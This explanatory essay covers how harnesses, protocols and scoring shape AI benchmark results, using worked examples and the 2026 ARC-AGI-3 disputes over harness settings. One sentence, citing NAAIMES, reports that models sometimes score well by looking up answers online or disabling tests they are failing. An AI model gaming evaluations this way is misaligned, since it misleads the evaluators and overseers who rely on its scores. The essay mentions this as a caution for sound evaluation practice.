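# Comparing AI evaluation results across studies: engineered pipelines and native model performance

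## What an evaluation score is a score of

An AI evaluation is a test in which the tester gives an AI system an input and applies some grading logic to the output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives roughly this definition. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tests, and its headline score is usually an average. A score of 76% on a set of questions means that 76% of the answers matched the answer key.

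Most tests of early language models graded a single response to a prompt. Many current benchmarks instead set tasks that take dozens of turns, such as repairing a piece of software or sorting out a refused insurance claim across several websites. A language model can't do these tasks alone because it only produces text. Other software, called the *harness* (or "scaffold"), has to turn that text into actions such as a database query or a mouse click and feed the results back. A model acting through a harness is an agent. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) argues that an agent's score is therefore a property of the model and the harness together. In the paper's own experiments, the harness, including its fit with particular models, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. So a difference between the scores in two papers may not reflect a difference between the models.

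### One attempt, step by step

One of the 107 tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark concerns a patient with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, who arrives at hospital with frequent bloody stools and systemic symptoms. The agent must work out which severity and risk calculators are needed to answer the clinician's question, find their inputs in the patient's record, compute them, and write every value to an answer file. The record is in a small database that also contains many irrelevant values.

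The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive on this turn. This includes instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the clinician's request, but nothing yet from the record. The model responds with text, most likely a request to run a query on the database. The harness parses that request, runs the query, and adds the result to its stored state. It then builds a new context from the updated state, and the loop repeats for the next lab value or calculation.

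Each of these steps involves small design choices. For example, the model's request might contain a stray comma. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a strict parser will record a failed tool call, while a permissive one will repair the request and continue, so the same output can fail under one harness and succeed under another.

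A stopping rule ends the run when the model gives a final reply or the run hits a limit. Wang and colleagues gave every run one hour, but the harnesses also had their own limits. One harness, ZeroClaw, shipped with a cap of about eleven rounds of tool use, after which it dropped the list of tools from the context. The researchers raised the cap to 200 so that the harness could complete the tasks.

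For the calculator tasks, the scorer then multiplies the F1 score for choosing calculators by the share of required values that are correct. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen calculators that the task required) with recall (the share of required calculators that the agent chose). A value counts as correct if it is within 2% of the reference value or within 0.1 of it. If a task requires three calculators with one value each, and the agent picks two of them plus a wrong one, precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is also 2/3. If the agent gets only one of the three required values right, the score is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22. A scorer that gave credit only for a perfect answer file would have given the same run zero.

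A score also depends on what the scorer checks. Wang and colleagues read the answer file or, if it was missing or empty, the agent's final reply; reading only the file would have changed their ranking of harnesses. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript (the full record of the run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). For example, a flight-booking agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

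### The same attempt in symbols

Wang and colleagues define a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, for context, update and stopping. The harness runs a model $m$ on a task $x$, starting from an initial state $s_0$. The subscript $t$ counts turns. The state $s_t$ holds everything that persists between turns: the history so far, files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. On each turn the harness first makes a context $c_t$ out of that state:

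$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

The model then produces a response $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The right-hand side stands for the model's probability distribution over possible responses to that context, and the tilde means "drawn at random from", so $a_t$ is the one response that the model happened to produce. Finally the harness executes the response in the task environment:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$$

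This step yields the next state $s_{t+1}$ and an observation $o_t$, such as the result of the query. Before every turn, the harness also applies the stopping rule $T_h$ to the current state and continues while the result is 0.

The loop produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of the whole run, and the task's scoring rule $R_x$ converts it into a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. A benchmark score is the average of $Y$ over the tasks, and often over repeated runs as well. Because $a_t$ is drawn at random, the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran everything three times.

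The model appears in the three equations once, as $\pi_m$. Everything else on their right-hand sides belongs to the harness and the task. (The separation is a little less clean than it looks, because $U_h$ may itself call a model, for instance to summarise a history that has grown too long.)

A question that a model answers in one response, without tools, fits the same scheme. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a "degenerate special case" of an agent call. $C_h$ pastes the question into a prompt template, and $T_h$ stops after one response. This setup still includes the template and some code that extracts the answer, so even the simplest evaluation scores a model inside a minimal harness.

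*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same software into six interfaces instead of three: observation, context, control, action, update and governance (permissions, budgets and checks). It treats repeated and parallel generations as part of the harness, and the environment and the criteria for success as outside it. Under this definition, a program that asks a model the same question five times and takes a vote is one harness making one attempt.

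### What belongs to what

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper, and some of the variation affects what a comparison compares.

The *model* is the trained network together with its reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much working the network produces before it answers. An example is GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) instead assigns everything other than the model to the harness, including sampling parameters and even the choice of model. But changing the effort setting alone can alter what a network achieves on a question, so a model's name is incomplete without it. The requested setting also may not take effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, found that one hosting route for GPT-OSS-120B dropped the setting before it reached the host, and all three effort levels performed the same.

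In the documentation of Anthropic's coding product, as summarised in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Claude Code, for example, is the *harness* and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic uses *evaluation harness* to mean the separate infrastructure that assigns tasks, records runs and grades them, whichever agent is being tested.

*Orchestration* is how a harness handles context, tools, loops, retries, checking and voting for a given model. For example, ZeroClaw has an optional check that sends the model one reminder if the answer file is missing. *Architecture* is which trained or programmed components do the work and how they connect, as when a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a language model. The border between the two can be unclear. A search engine attached to a model is part of the architecture, but the rule for when to consult it is orchestration.

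*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on data chosen for a task or domain, for instance several thousand solved dosage calculations. In the notation above, fine-tuning changes $\pi_m$, whereas orchestration changes only $C_h$, $U_h$ or $T_h$. A fine-tuned model is therefore, strictly, a different model from the one its developers started with, even if its name hardly changes.

A *system* is a model together with its harness and any other components, as tested. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark on organising scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses and counts 45 systems. An *engineered pipeline* is a system built for a particular task by adding components, task-specific training or elaborate orchestration to a model. One example would be a small model fine-tuned on insurance correspondence, with a search over policy documents and a program that checks the model's figures.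 People often contrast such pipelines with a model's *native performance*, its score with little or no task-specific apparatus, though they disagree about how much apparatus is acceptable.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, defines the *protocol* as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, from choosing test items to scoring outputs. That definition includes prompt formatting, which Wang and colleagues count as part of the harness. For comparing studies, it is more useful to limit "protocol" to everything fixed about the test other than the system being tested: the tasks and their version, the number of attempts, the budget, the permissions and the scoring. Wang and colleagues' protocol, for example, had 107 tasks, three runs of each, an hour per run, and no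 access to the graders or the reference answers.

### Two studies that do not match

In an invented example, Study A reports 81% on 500 questions. Its system uses a small model that the developers fine-tuned for the subject. It also uses retrieval (a search step that puts relevant documents into the context) and a majority vote, in which the harness collects five answers to each question and submits the most common one. Study B reports 76% on a different sample of 500 questions from the same pool. Its system is a large general-purpose model that answers each question once, without tools.

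| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 81% (405 of 500) | 76% (380 of 500) |
| Model | small | large, general-purpose |
| Training for the task | fine-tuned | none |
| Outside information | retrieved documents | none |
| Answers generated per question | five | one |
| Answer submitted | the most common of five | the only one |
| Model calls for the whole test | at least 2,500 | 500 |
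| Questions | one sample of 500 | a different sample of 500 |

The studies differ in nearly every respect, including their models, training, architecture, orchestration and questions. The different questions alone create uncertainty. If each study drew its 500 questions at random, each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points either way, by the usual formula for a proportion, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$.

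A short report may also omit whether both studies used the same prompt, whether both accepted answers in the wrong format, what effort setting the large model used, and whether the small model's training data or search index included some of the test questions. NAAIMES warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. Zhu and colleagues call the general difficulty an identification problem: a gap between two scores may come from the models' abilities, but it may also come from how well a harness suits a model, an environment that changed between runs, or the habits of a particular evaluator.

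From scores of 81 and 76, a reader might conclude that Study A's system is the more accurate of the two on questions like these, that fine-tuning a small model can make up for its size, or that the large model would still score lower if it also had retrieval and voting. Some of these claims require stronger evidence than others, so the same two scores might be decent evidence for one and worthless for another.

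### Why people compare such numbers anyway

The obvious remedy is to run both systems on the same questions under the same rules, but often nobody does, partly because of the cost. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 runs to put five models through five harnesses, and on the browser tasks one of those pairings used about 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. Zhang and colleagues' study took 52,168 runs. Even matching published results through third-party hosts is laborious and costly, according to Epoch AI. Large developers run into trouble too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

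When a company withdraws a model that it served only through its own interface, outsiders can no longer test it. Harnesses go out of date even faster. Claude Code updates itself, and Wang and colleagues' experiments ran on versions from 2.1.267 to 2.1.270, although they used a single version for each model.

In other cases, researchers cannot get the test questions. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has started an evaluation programme built on blind test data. Other privacy concerns restrict access to medical benchmarks. Wang and colleagues could use only 28 of the 54 tasks in one collection because the rest required credentials for access to the data.

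Published results can have wide gaps even when nothing is secret. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, tested 30 prominent language models under the same conditions. It found that earlier work had evaluated the average model on 17.9% of its core test scenarios. Two well-known models, T5 and an early one from Anthropic, had not been tested on any of the same datasets, so anyone ranking them from published results had to compare scores from different tests.

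## What "native performance" can mean

Study B's 76% is the sort of score people call native. A general-purpose model answered each question once without tools, and the harness did so little that few people would object to the label. Tests that run for many turns are harder to label. On turn 50, some software has to control how much the model still sees of what it wrote on turn 3, and no option is obviously the natural one.

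People define "native performance" in at least three ways. In the definitions below, $\bar{Y}(m,h)$ is the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$, on fixed tasks under a fixed protocol.

The *common-harness score* comes from one minimal harness, $h_0$, which the tester uses for every model:

$$\text{common}(m) = \bar{Y}(m, h_0)$$

The *provider-settings score* comes from the general-purpose settings that the model's own provider offers to all its customers. If $p(m)$ is the provider of model $m$, then:

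$$\text{provider}(m) = \bar{Y}(m, h_{p(m)})$$

The *best general score* is the highest score that anyone can get from the model using a harness that nobody built for the task. With $G$ for the set of all such harnesses:

$$\text{best}(m) = \max_{h \in G} \bar{Y}(m, h)$$

Comparing two models by their common-harness scores changes only $m$, while comparing models from different companies by their provider-settings scores changes both $m$ and $h$. The best general score is at least as high as the other two scores if $G$ contains the harnesses used for both. But nobody can try every harness in $G$, so any published figure for the best general score is a lower bound.

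A 2026 dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark produced scores under all three definitions. Changing the definition sometimes moved the same model's score by more than 30 percentage points.

### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games on a grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built it to test whether AI systems can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as people do. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The official leaderboard uses a different set, which ARC Prize calls semi-private. The public can't see these games, but they pass through AI companies' servers during testing, so some could leak.

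According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

At launch in March 2026, the second-best of ten first-time human players set the baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the median player on 14 April, along with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the second-best player needed 10 actions for a level, the median player 14, and a model 20, the model would score 25% under the launch rule and 49% under the new one. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not quite on the same scale.

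The official harness at launch gave every model the same system prompt and no custom software. It is minimal, but people still had to design it. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts either free text containing an action's name or a structured reply with exactly one action, and retries if a structured reply is invalid. Tools such as code execution are off by default.

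According to The Decoder, ARC Prize kept the harness this bare to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that goes into a system built for the task. Chollet added that ordinary people solve these games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI shouldn't need hand-crafted help either.

No frontier model reached 1% at launch, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In testing with Duke University, the same model scored 97.1% on one known game when it ran in a hand-crafted harness. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

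The 97.1% makes it unlikely that the low official scores came from an inability to read the grid or send valid moves. The 0% suggests that much of the winning strategy had come from the people who wrote the harness. Two games are limited evidence, and they may have differed in difficulty. Still, the result explains why the definition of the best general score has to exclude harnesses built for the task. Otherwise the score could credit Opus 4.6 with the harness programmers' understanding of a game. The experiment also provides a practical way to check whether a harness is as general as its builders claim, by running it on tasks they have never seen.

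### Retained reasoning and compaction

By July, the best official score was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Sol's low score puzzled its developers because the model had finished much longer video games elsewhere. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had earlier examined failures in the game logs of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. That study led OpenAI to examine Sol's logs in the same way.

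Models like Sol write out private reasoning before each reply. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol pressed "left", saw a block slide across the board, concluded that blocks slide until they hit a wall, and planned its next five moves. On the next turn, it could still see that it had pressed "left", along with a brief note, but not the theory or the plan. It had to work out the game again before every move. The *retained reasoning* setting keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation.

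The other setting is how to handle a conversation that gets too long. The official harness used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. *Compaction* instead replaces the old material with a summary.

Truncation starts early in games like these. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so it takes at least 4,096 characters, and the window can hold at most about 42 frames. A system that NVIDIA built around Opus 5 finished the 25 public games in 6,624 actions, or about 265 per game. At one frame per action, the window would cover less than a sixth of an average game even in that efficient run.

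With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. The squared scoring rule makes the gain look a little larger. A model that already finished every level could triple its score by cutting its actions by about 42%.

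The settings changed the context procedure $C_h$ and the update procedure $U_h$ from the previous section, but not the trained network $\pi_m$.

OpenAI objects to the common harness because it doesn't match how OpenAI trains and sells its models. In training, the models reason privately, and OpenAI keeps that reasoning in the history and summarises the history when it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, work the same way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests Sol under conditions that are rare in its training and use, and a low score there partly reflects the mismatch. So OpenAI recommends comparing models with both settings on.

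That is a good argument that 7.8% understated what Sol could do, but a weaker one about how Sol compares with other companies' models, since those might also do better in a harness their own developers chose.

### Why 38.3% does not beat 30.2%

The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's write-up doesn't mention Opus 5, and the two scores differ in at least four ways.

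The most obvious difference is that OpenAI used the public games, whereas Opus 5's official score comes from the semi-private ones. It isn't clear which set is easier. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher, but Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones in the official harness. Developers and models can also become familiar with the public games, which would raise scores on them regardless of difficulty.

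Converting Sol's 38.3% into a semi-private score requires an untested assumption about how scores on the two sets relate. If the ratio between them stayed the same, Sol would score 38.3 × 7.8/13.3, or about 22.5%. If the gap of 5.5 points stayed the same, it would score 32.8%. Opus 5's 30.2% lies between these two estimates. If the semi-private games are easier, as ARC Prize states in its policy, Sol might score above 38.3%.

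The harnesses and effort settings also differ. Sol ran in OpenAI's own setup, with retained reasoning and compaction, while Opus 5 ran in ARC Prize's. Sol ran at maximum effort, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a result only at "High" because the testing window was short. OpenAI ran its own test, whereas ARC Prize verified the score for Opus 5.

The comparison between 30.2% and 7.8% looks much cleaner because both are official scores on the semi-private games, but it may have a different flaw. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had reached Sol through an older type of API (the interface through which a program calls a model) that lacked features already present in the Claude API. If so, the same harness code might have preserved more for Opus 5 than for Sol. Using the same harness standardizes only the tester's side, and providers' servers may still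 treat identical requests differently.

The gain from 13.3% to 38.3% is more reliable evidence, though for a narrower claim. Both results come from the same model and the same games, so the settings probably account for most of the gain.

### Chollet's line and the case for parity

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses in his reply if they were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all API users. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions, but the hand-crafted harness that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game does not.

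He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue", because different providers would then run under different settings. He thought this was acceptable if the tester clearly reported the settings and the cost.

The case for parity is that people want to know why one model scored higher than another. If each provider uses its own software for managing memory, that software could also explain the gap. ARC Prize says it tries to use exactly the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. It had earlier made a similar argument against self-reported scores, which often differ in prompting methods and choice of data. A simple harness can also expose weaknesses that a more elaborate one would hide.

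OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree mostly about whether a model's memory of its own reasoning belongs to the model or counts as outside help. OpenAI can point out that the model produced the reasoning itself and the harness only returns it. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. Compaction is less clear, because the provider designs how the summary is made, and a good summariser could improve a mediocre player's score. But rolling truncation, a rather crude method, is also a design decision.

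### Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the *Standard harness* lets a model select notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter harness* preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

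| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in US dollars, Standard | Cost in US dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 | 19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,791 | 23,457 |

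The model, games and tester stay the same within each row, so this comparison avoids most of the problems of comparing 38.3% with 30.2%. At maximum effort, the adapter added 35.9 points and cut the cost by about a third. Astra also scored higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness at "max". Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that, on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were roughly 3.66 times faster.

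In the Standard harness, higher effort often cost less because, according to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls to the model.

Changing the reasoning effort moved Astra's scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by at most 3.2 in the adapter. Astra already scores 97% in the adapter and has almost no room to improve, so the small range there doesn't show that effort has stopped mattering. The Standard harness remains useful partly because Astra still fails in it, which leaves room for a stronger setting to score higher than a weaker one.

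Oddly, Astra scored only half as much in the "low" row as it did with no reasoning. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible text, which the Standard harness can carry forward. The difference may also be chance. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

The same policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at 10,000 dollars, but every run in the table exceeded that. Sol's run did too, costing close to 20,000 dollars according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. A written policy is therefore not always a reliable guide to the protocol a tester followed.

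Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the comparison too. It exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next because Astra's score used provider settings and Sol's used a common harness. Astra's 62.7% is the better match for Sol's 7.8%, and is still about eight times as high.

### Had the Standard harness changed?

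That match holds only if Sol and Astra ran in the same Standard harness, and some evidence suggests they did. Constantin attributes Sol's 7.8% to the Standard harness. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* divide ARC-AGI-3 results between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, with no separate category for older runs. The scoring rule probably stayed the same too, since the last change in ARC Prize's changelog dates from April, before Sol's test.

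However, the changelog covers the toolkit that runs and scores the games. The harness code that connects to the models is in a separate repository, so it could have changed without an entry in that log. Descriptions of the harness also differ slightly. In July, OpenAI described a harness that showed the model its past moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the text grew too long. In September, ARC Prize described a harness that lets the model keep chosen notes throughout a game. Both may describe the same software. But if notes used to disappear with the old messages and now survive, the harness gave Astra a better memory than Sol, and part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is due to the harness.

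So the question remains open. Better notes alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points, but it is an assumption that the runs used the same harness. Anyone who relies on the comparison should check which version of the code each run used.

### How general is a general harness?

Chollet's line is easy to apply to an API setting that existed before the benchmark, but harder to apply to a complete agent. Soon after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the AI company Symbolica published a high score from a harness it called general. In a forum discussion of the company's post, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter objected that Symbolica had run a custom harness on what amounted to training problems. Another pointed out that the score came from the 25 public games, which are meant for development and testing.

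The most striking score of this kind is the 100% that NVIDIA researchers reported in August 2026 for AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a system they ran with Opus 5. They tested it only on the 25 public games, where it completed all 183 levels. NVIDIA states that these are not results on the semi-private or fully private sets and, according to a note on the post, later edited the wording to make this clearer.

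It is reasonable to call AVO general. NVIDIA first used it to write faster code for graphics processors, in one case running it continuously for seven days. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that can steer the main agent towards a different strategy when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept this agent and connected it to a new task interface, which used several ideas from VISTA, an earlier system for playing the same games. The agent itself probably meets Chollet's standard, but the interface is at least questionable because it drew on other people's experience with the benchmark.

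In a subheading, NVIDIA describes Opus 5 as going from "a 30% model baseline" to 100% as part of AVO, but later warns readers not to treat the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The warning is right because the 30% comes from the semi-private games and the 100% from the public ones, and the reasoning settings also differ. VISTA also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624, so whatever made the difference wasn't unique to AVO.

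Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* is another vendor's report of a near-perfect score with Opus 5, this one using a general-purpose software kit for building agents. Its runner writes the history of moves to a log file, and the agent reads the log and writes its next plan to another file. Keeping a log is a general technique, but the runner also validates and executes moves, which is specific to the game, although every agent needs something like it to play.

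No harness can play a game without some code that specifies the format of a move, so a strict ban on all knowledge of the benchmark's format would exclude ARC Prize's own harness. A more useful test is whether the gain holds on games the builders haven't seen. Astra's 99.9% has passed that test, to the extent that the semi-private set has stayed private. AVO scored 100% on the public games but hasn't yet been tested on unseen ones.

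### Which score for which purpose

Sorting the main results by definition shows how few of them match. A dash means that none of the reports above gives a score.

| Model | Common-harness score | Provider-settings score | Score in a separate general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% semi-private | – | 100% public (AVO) |
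| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private | – |

Only the common-harness column compares all three models on the same games, so its scores are the best choice for comparing models or tracking progress over time. On this measure, the official record rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September, and no provider's private software can account for the whole rise. But a minimal harness favours models that cope well with whatever it leaves out. Sol's 7.8%, for example, was a poor guide to how the model would play with its memory intact.

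Provider-settings scores are more useful to someone choosing a product. A developer who builds on OpenAI's API can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, so the 99.9% is closer to how Astra will perform for her in games like these. But a ranking based on such scores compares systems rather than models, and it can go out of date when a company improves its summariser, even if the model stays the same.

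The best general score is suited to questions about what a model can do at all. Every published figure is a lower bound, so it can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A score of 99.9% shows that Astra can learn these games. Sol's earlier score of 7.8% didn't show that Sol couldn't, and changing two settings was enough to reveal much more ability. An argument that a model lacks an ability needs evidence that people seriously tried to elicit it.

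Whichever definition an author chooses, they should name the harness when they report "native" performance. The boundary also moves over time, since a technique that counts as engineering in one year's comparison may be part of the bare model in the next. According to The Decoder, chain-of-thought prompting began as an outside technique for getting models to reason in steps, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from current harnesses to be built into models too.

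A tester also cannot avoid the problem by removing the harness, because the model would then never see the game. Before each move, $C_h$ can pass on the full history, the last 175,000 characters, a summary, or only the latest frame, and each choice helps some models more than others.

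## Which claim the comparison is meant to support

The conclusion someone wants to draw determines whether the invented scores from the first section, 81% in Study A and 76% in Study B, are comparable. A buyer choosing between the two finished products can learn something from them. A researcher who wants to know whether the small model is better than the large one learns almost nothing, because the retrieval or the voting could account for the whole gap.

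*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows a procedure for such cases from validity theory, the study of what conclusions test scores justify. The person using a score first states the inference they want to draw and the conditions under which it would hold. They then collect evidence on each condition and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, since the purpose affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the scoring.

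### Five claims

Most comparisons of AI scores are meant to support one of these claims:

| Claim | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model X is better than model Y | tasks, scoring, attempts, budget, permissions and harness, ideally over several harnesses | the model |
| System X is better than system Y | tasks, scoring, attempts, budget and permissions | model, training and harness |
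| X would score about this much elsewhere | the test and the place where people will use X | nothing that affects the score |
| The field has advanced by this much | tasks, scoring, and the rule for choosing what to test at each date | the models or systems |
| A capable user could get at least this performance | the tester's resources and the user's | nearly everything else |

The claim about models needs the most matching, and even a shared harness may not be enough because it may suit one model better than the other. NAAIMES recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way, but that they decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on their goal. A prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Testers can therefore give both models identical prompts or tune the prompts equally carefully for each, but the two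 approaches support slightly different claims.

For a claim about systems, the harness and the training belong to the things being compared, so they can differ freely. Suppose Studies A and B used the same scoring rules and drew their questions at random from the same pool. The gap of 5 points then has a 95% margin of error of about 5.1 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times 0.19}{500}+\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{500}}\approx 0.051$$

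The evidence that Study A's system is more accurate is borderline. If the buyer cares about accuracy at a given price, the scores are even weaker evidence for Study A's system, because it made at least five times as many model calls.

The third claim can be about a single system. A hospital that reads "76%" may want to know whether the same model would get about 76% on the hospital's own questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized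 accuracy. The 3.5-point margin for each study in the first section is for generalized accuracy, so it covers new questions from the same pool but not a different kind of question or the hospital's own harness.

Claims about progress need a consistent rule for what to test at each date. Testing each year's models in one fixed harness measures progress in models. Testing the best system that anyone can buy or build each year also counts improvements in harnesses. The press comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% used a different rule for each. Claims about the amount of progress also require an unchanged scoring rule, and ARC Prize changed its human baseline in April. Even if the test stays the same, later models have had more opportunity to train on its public questions.

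The fifth claim matters most for dangerous capabilities. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network needs to know what a determined person could get the model to do, not how it ranks against other models. Such a person can write a harness for the task, fine-tune the model if its weights are available, and try many prompts. An evaluation can therefore use a harness built for the task if that person could plausibly build it too, even though such harnesses had to be excluded from the best general score in the previous section.

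A high score can support this claim by itself, provided the success was real. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes score well by finding the answers online or disabling tests they're failing. It also recommends tuning prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Without that separation, the score may only show what a user could achieve on tasks they had already studied.

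Like the best general score, a published figure is only a lower bound on achievable performance. In the invented example, anyone who can reproduce Study A's fine-tuning and retrieval can reach at least 81%, and anyone with access to the large model can reach at least 76%. Both claims can be true however the studies differ.

### Signal and error

The first two claims are easy to confuse because people read both off the same leaderboard. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how much better leaderboards support one than the other. They used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. Unlike older test theory, which puts all the error in a score into one term, it divides the error by source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in a study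 of human and machine markers.

Suppose several teachers mark the same students' essays, and the school wants to rank the students. The students are then the *object of measurement*. The *signal* is the differences between students that would persist with other teachers and other essay topics. The *error* is anything else that can change the ranking. A strict teacher who lowers every mark by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but a teacher who loves one student's style can.

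With AI agents, the tasks are like the essay topics and the harnesses are a bit like the teachers. The boost a model gets from a harness that suits it is error if the object of measurement is the model, because the boost might disappear in another harness, but signal if the object is the system, because the buyer gets the harness along with the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks that use language models as judges, notes that some earlier work instead took the test item as the object. That approach assesses the quality of the annotations but doesn't show whether the benchmark can rank systems.

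Hardy and colleagues recorded each run as a pass or a fail and modelled the log-odds of a pass. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, log-odds of 1 about 73%, and log-odds of 2 about 88%. In the notation of the earlier sections, the log-odds that model $m$ in harness $h$ passes task $x$ are:

$$\eta_{xmh} = \beta_0 + u_x + u_m + u_h + u_{xm} + u_{xh} + u_{mh}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The next three terms are how easy the task is ($u_x$), how good the model is ($u_m$) and how good the harness is ($u_h$). The last three are interactions, which capture how well a model suits a particular task ($u_{xm}$), how well a harness suits a particular task ($u_{xh}$) and how well a model and a harness suit each other ($u_{mh}$). Each $u$ varies around zero, and its variance is written $\sigma^2$ with the same subscript.

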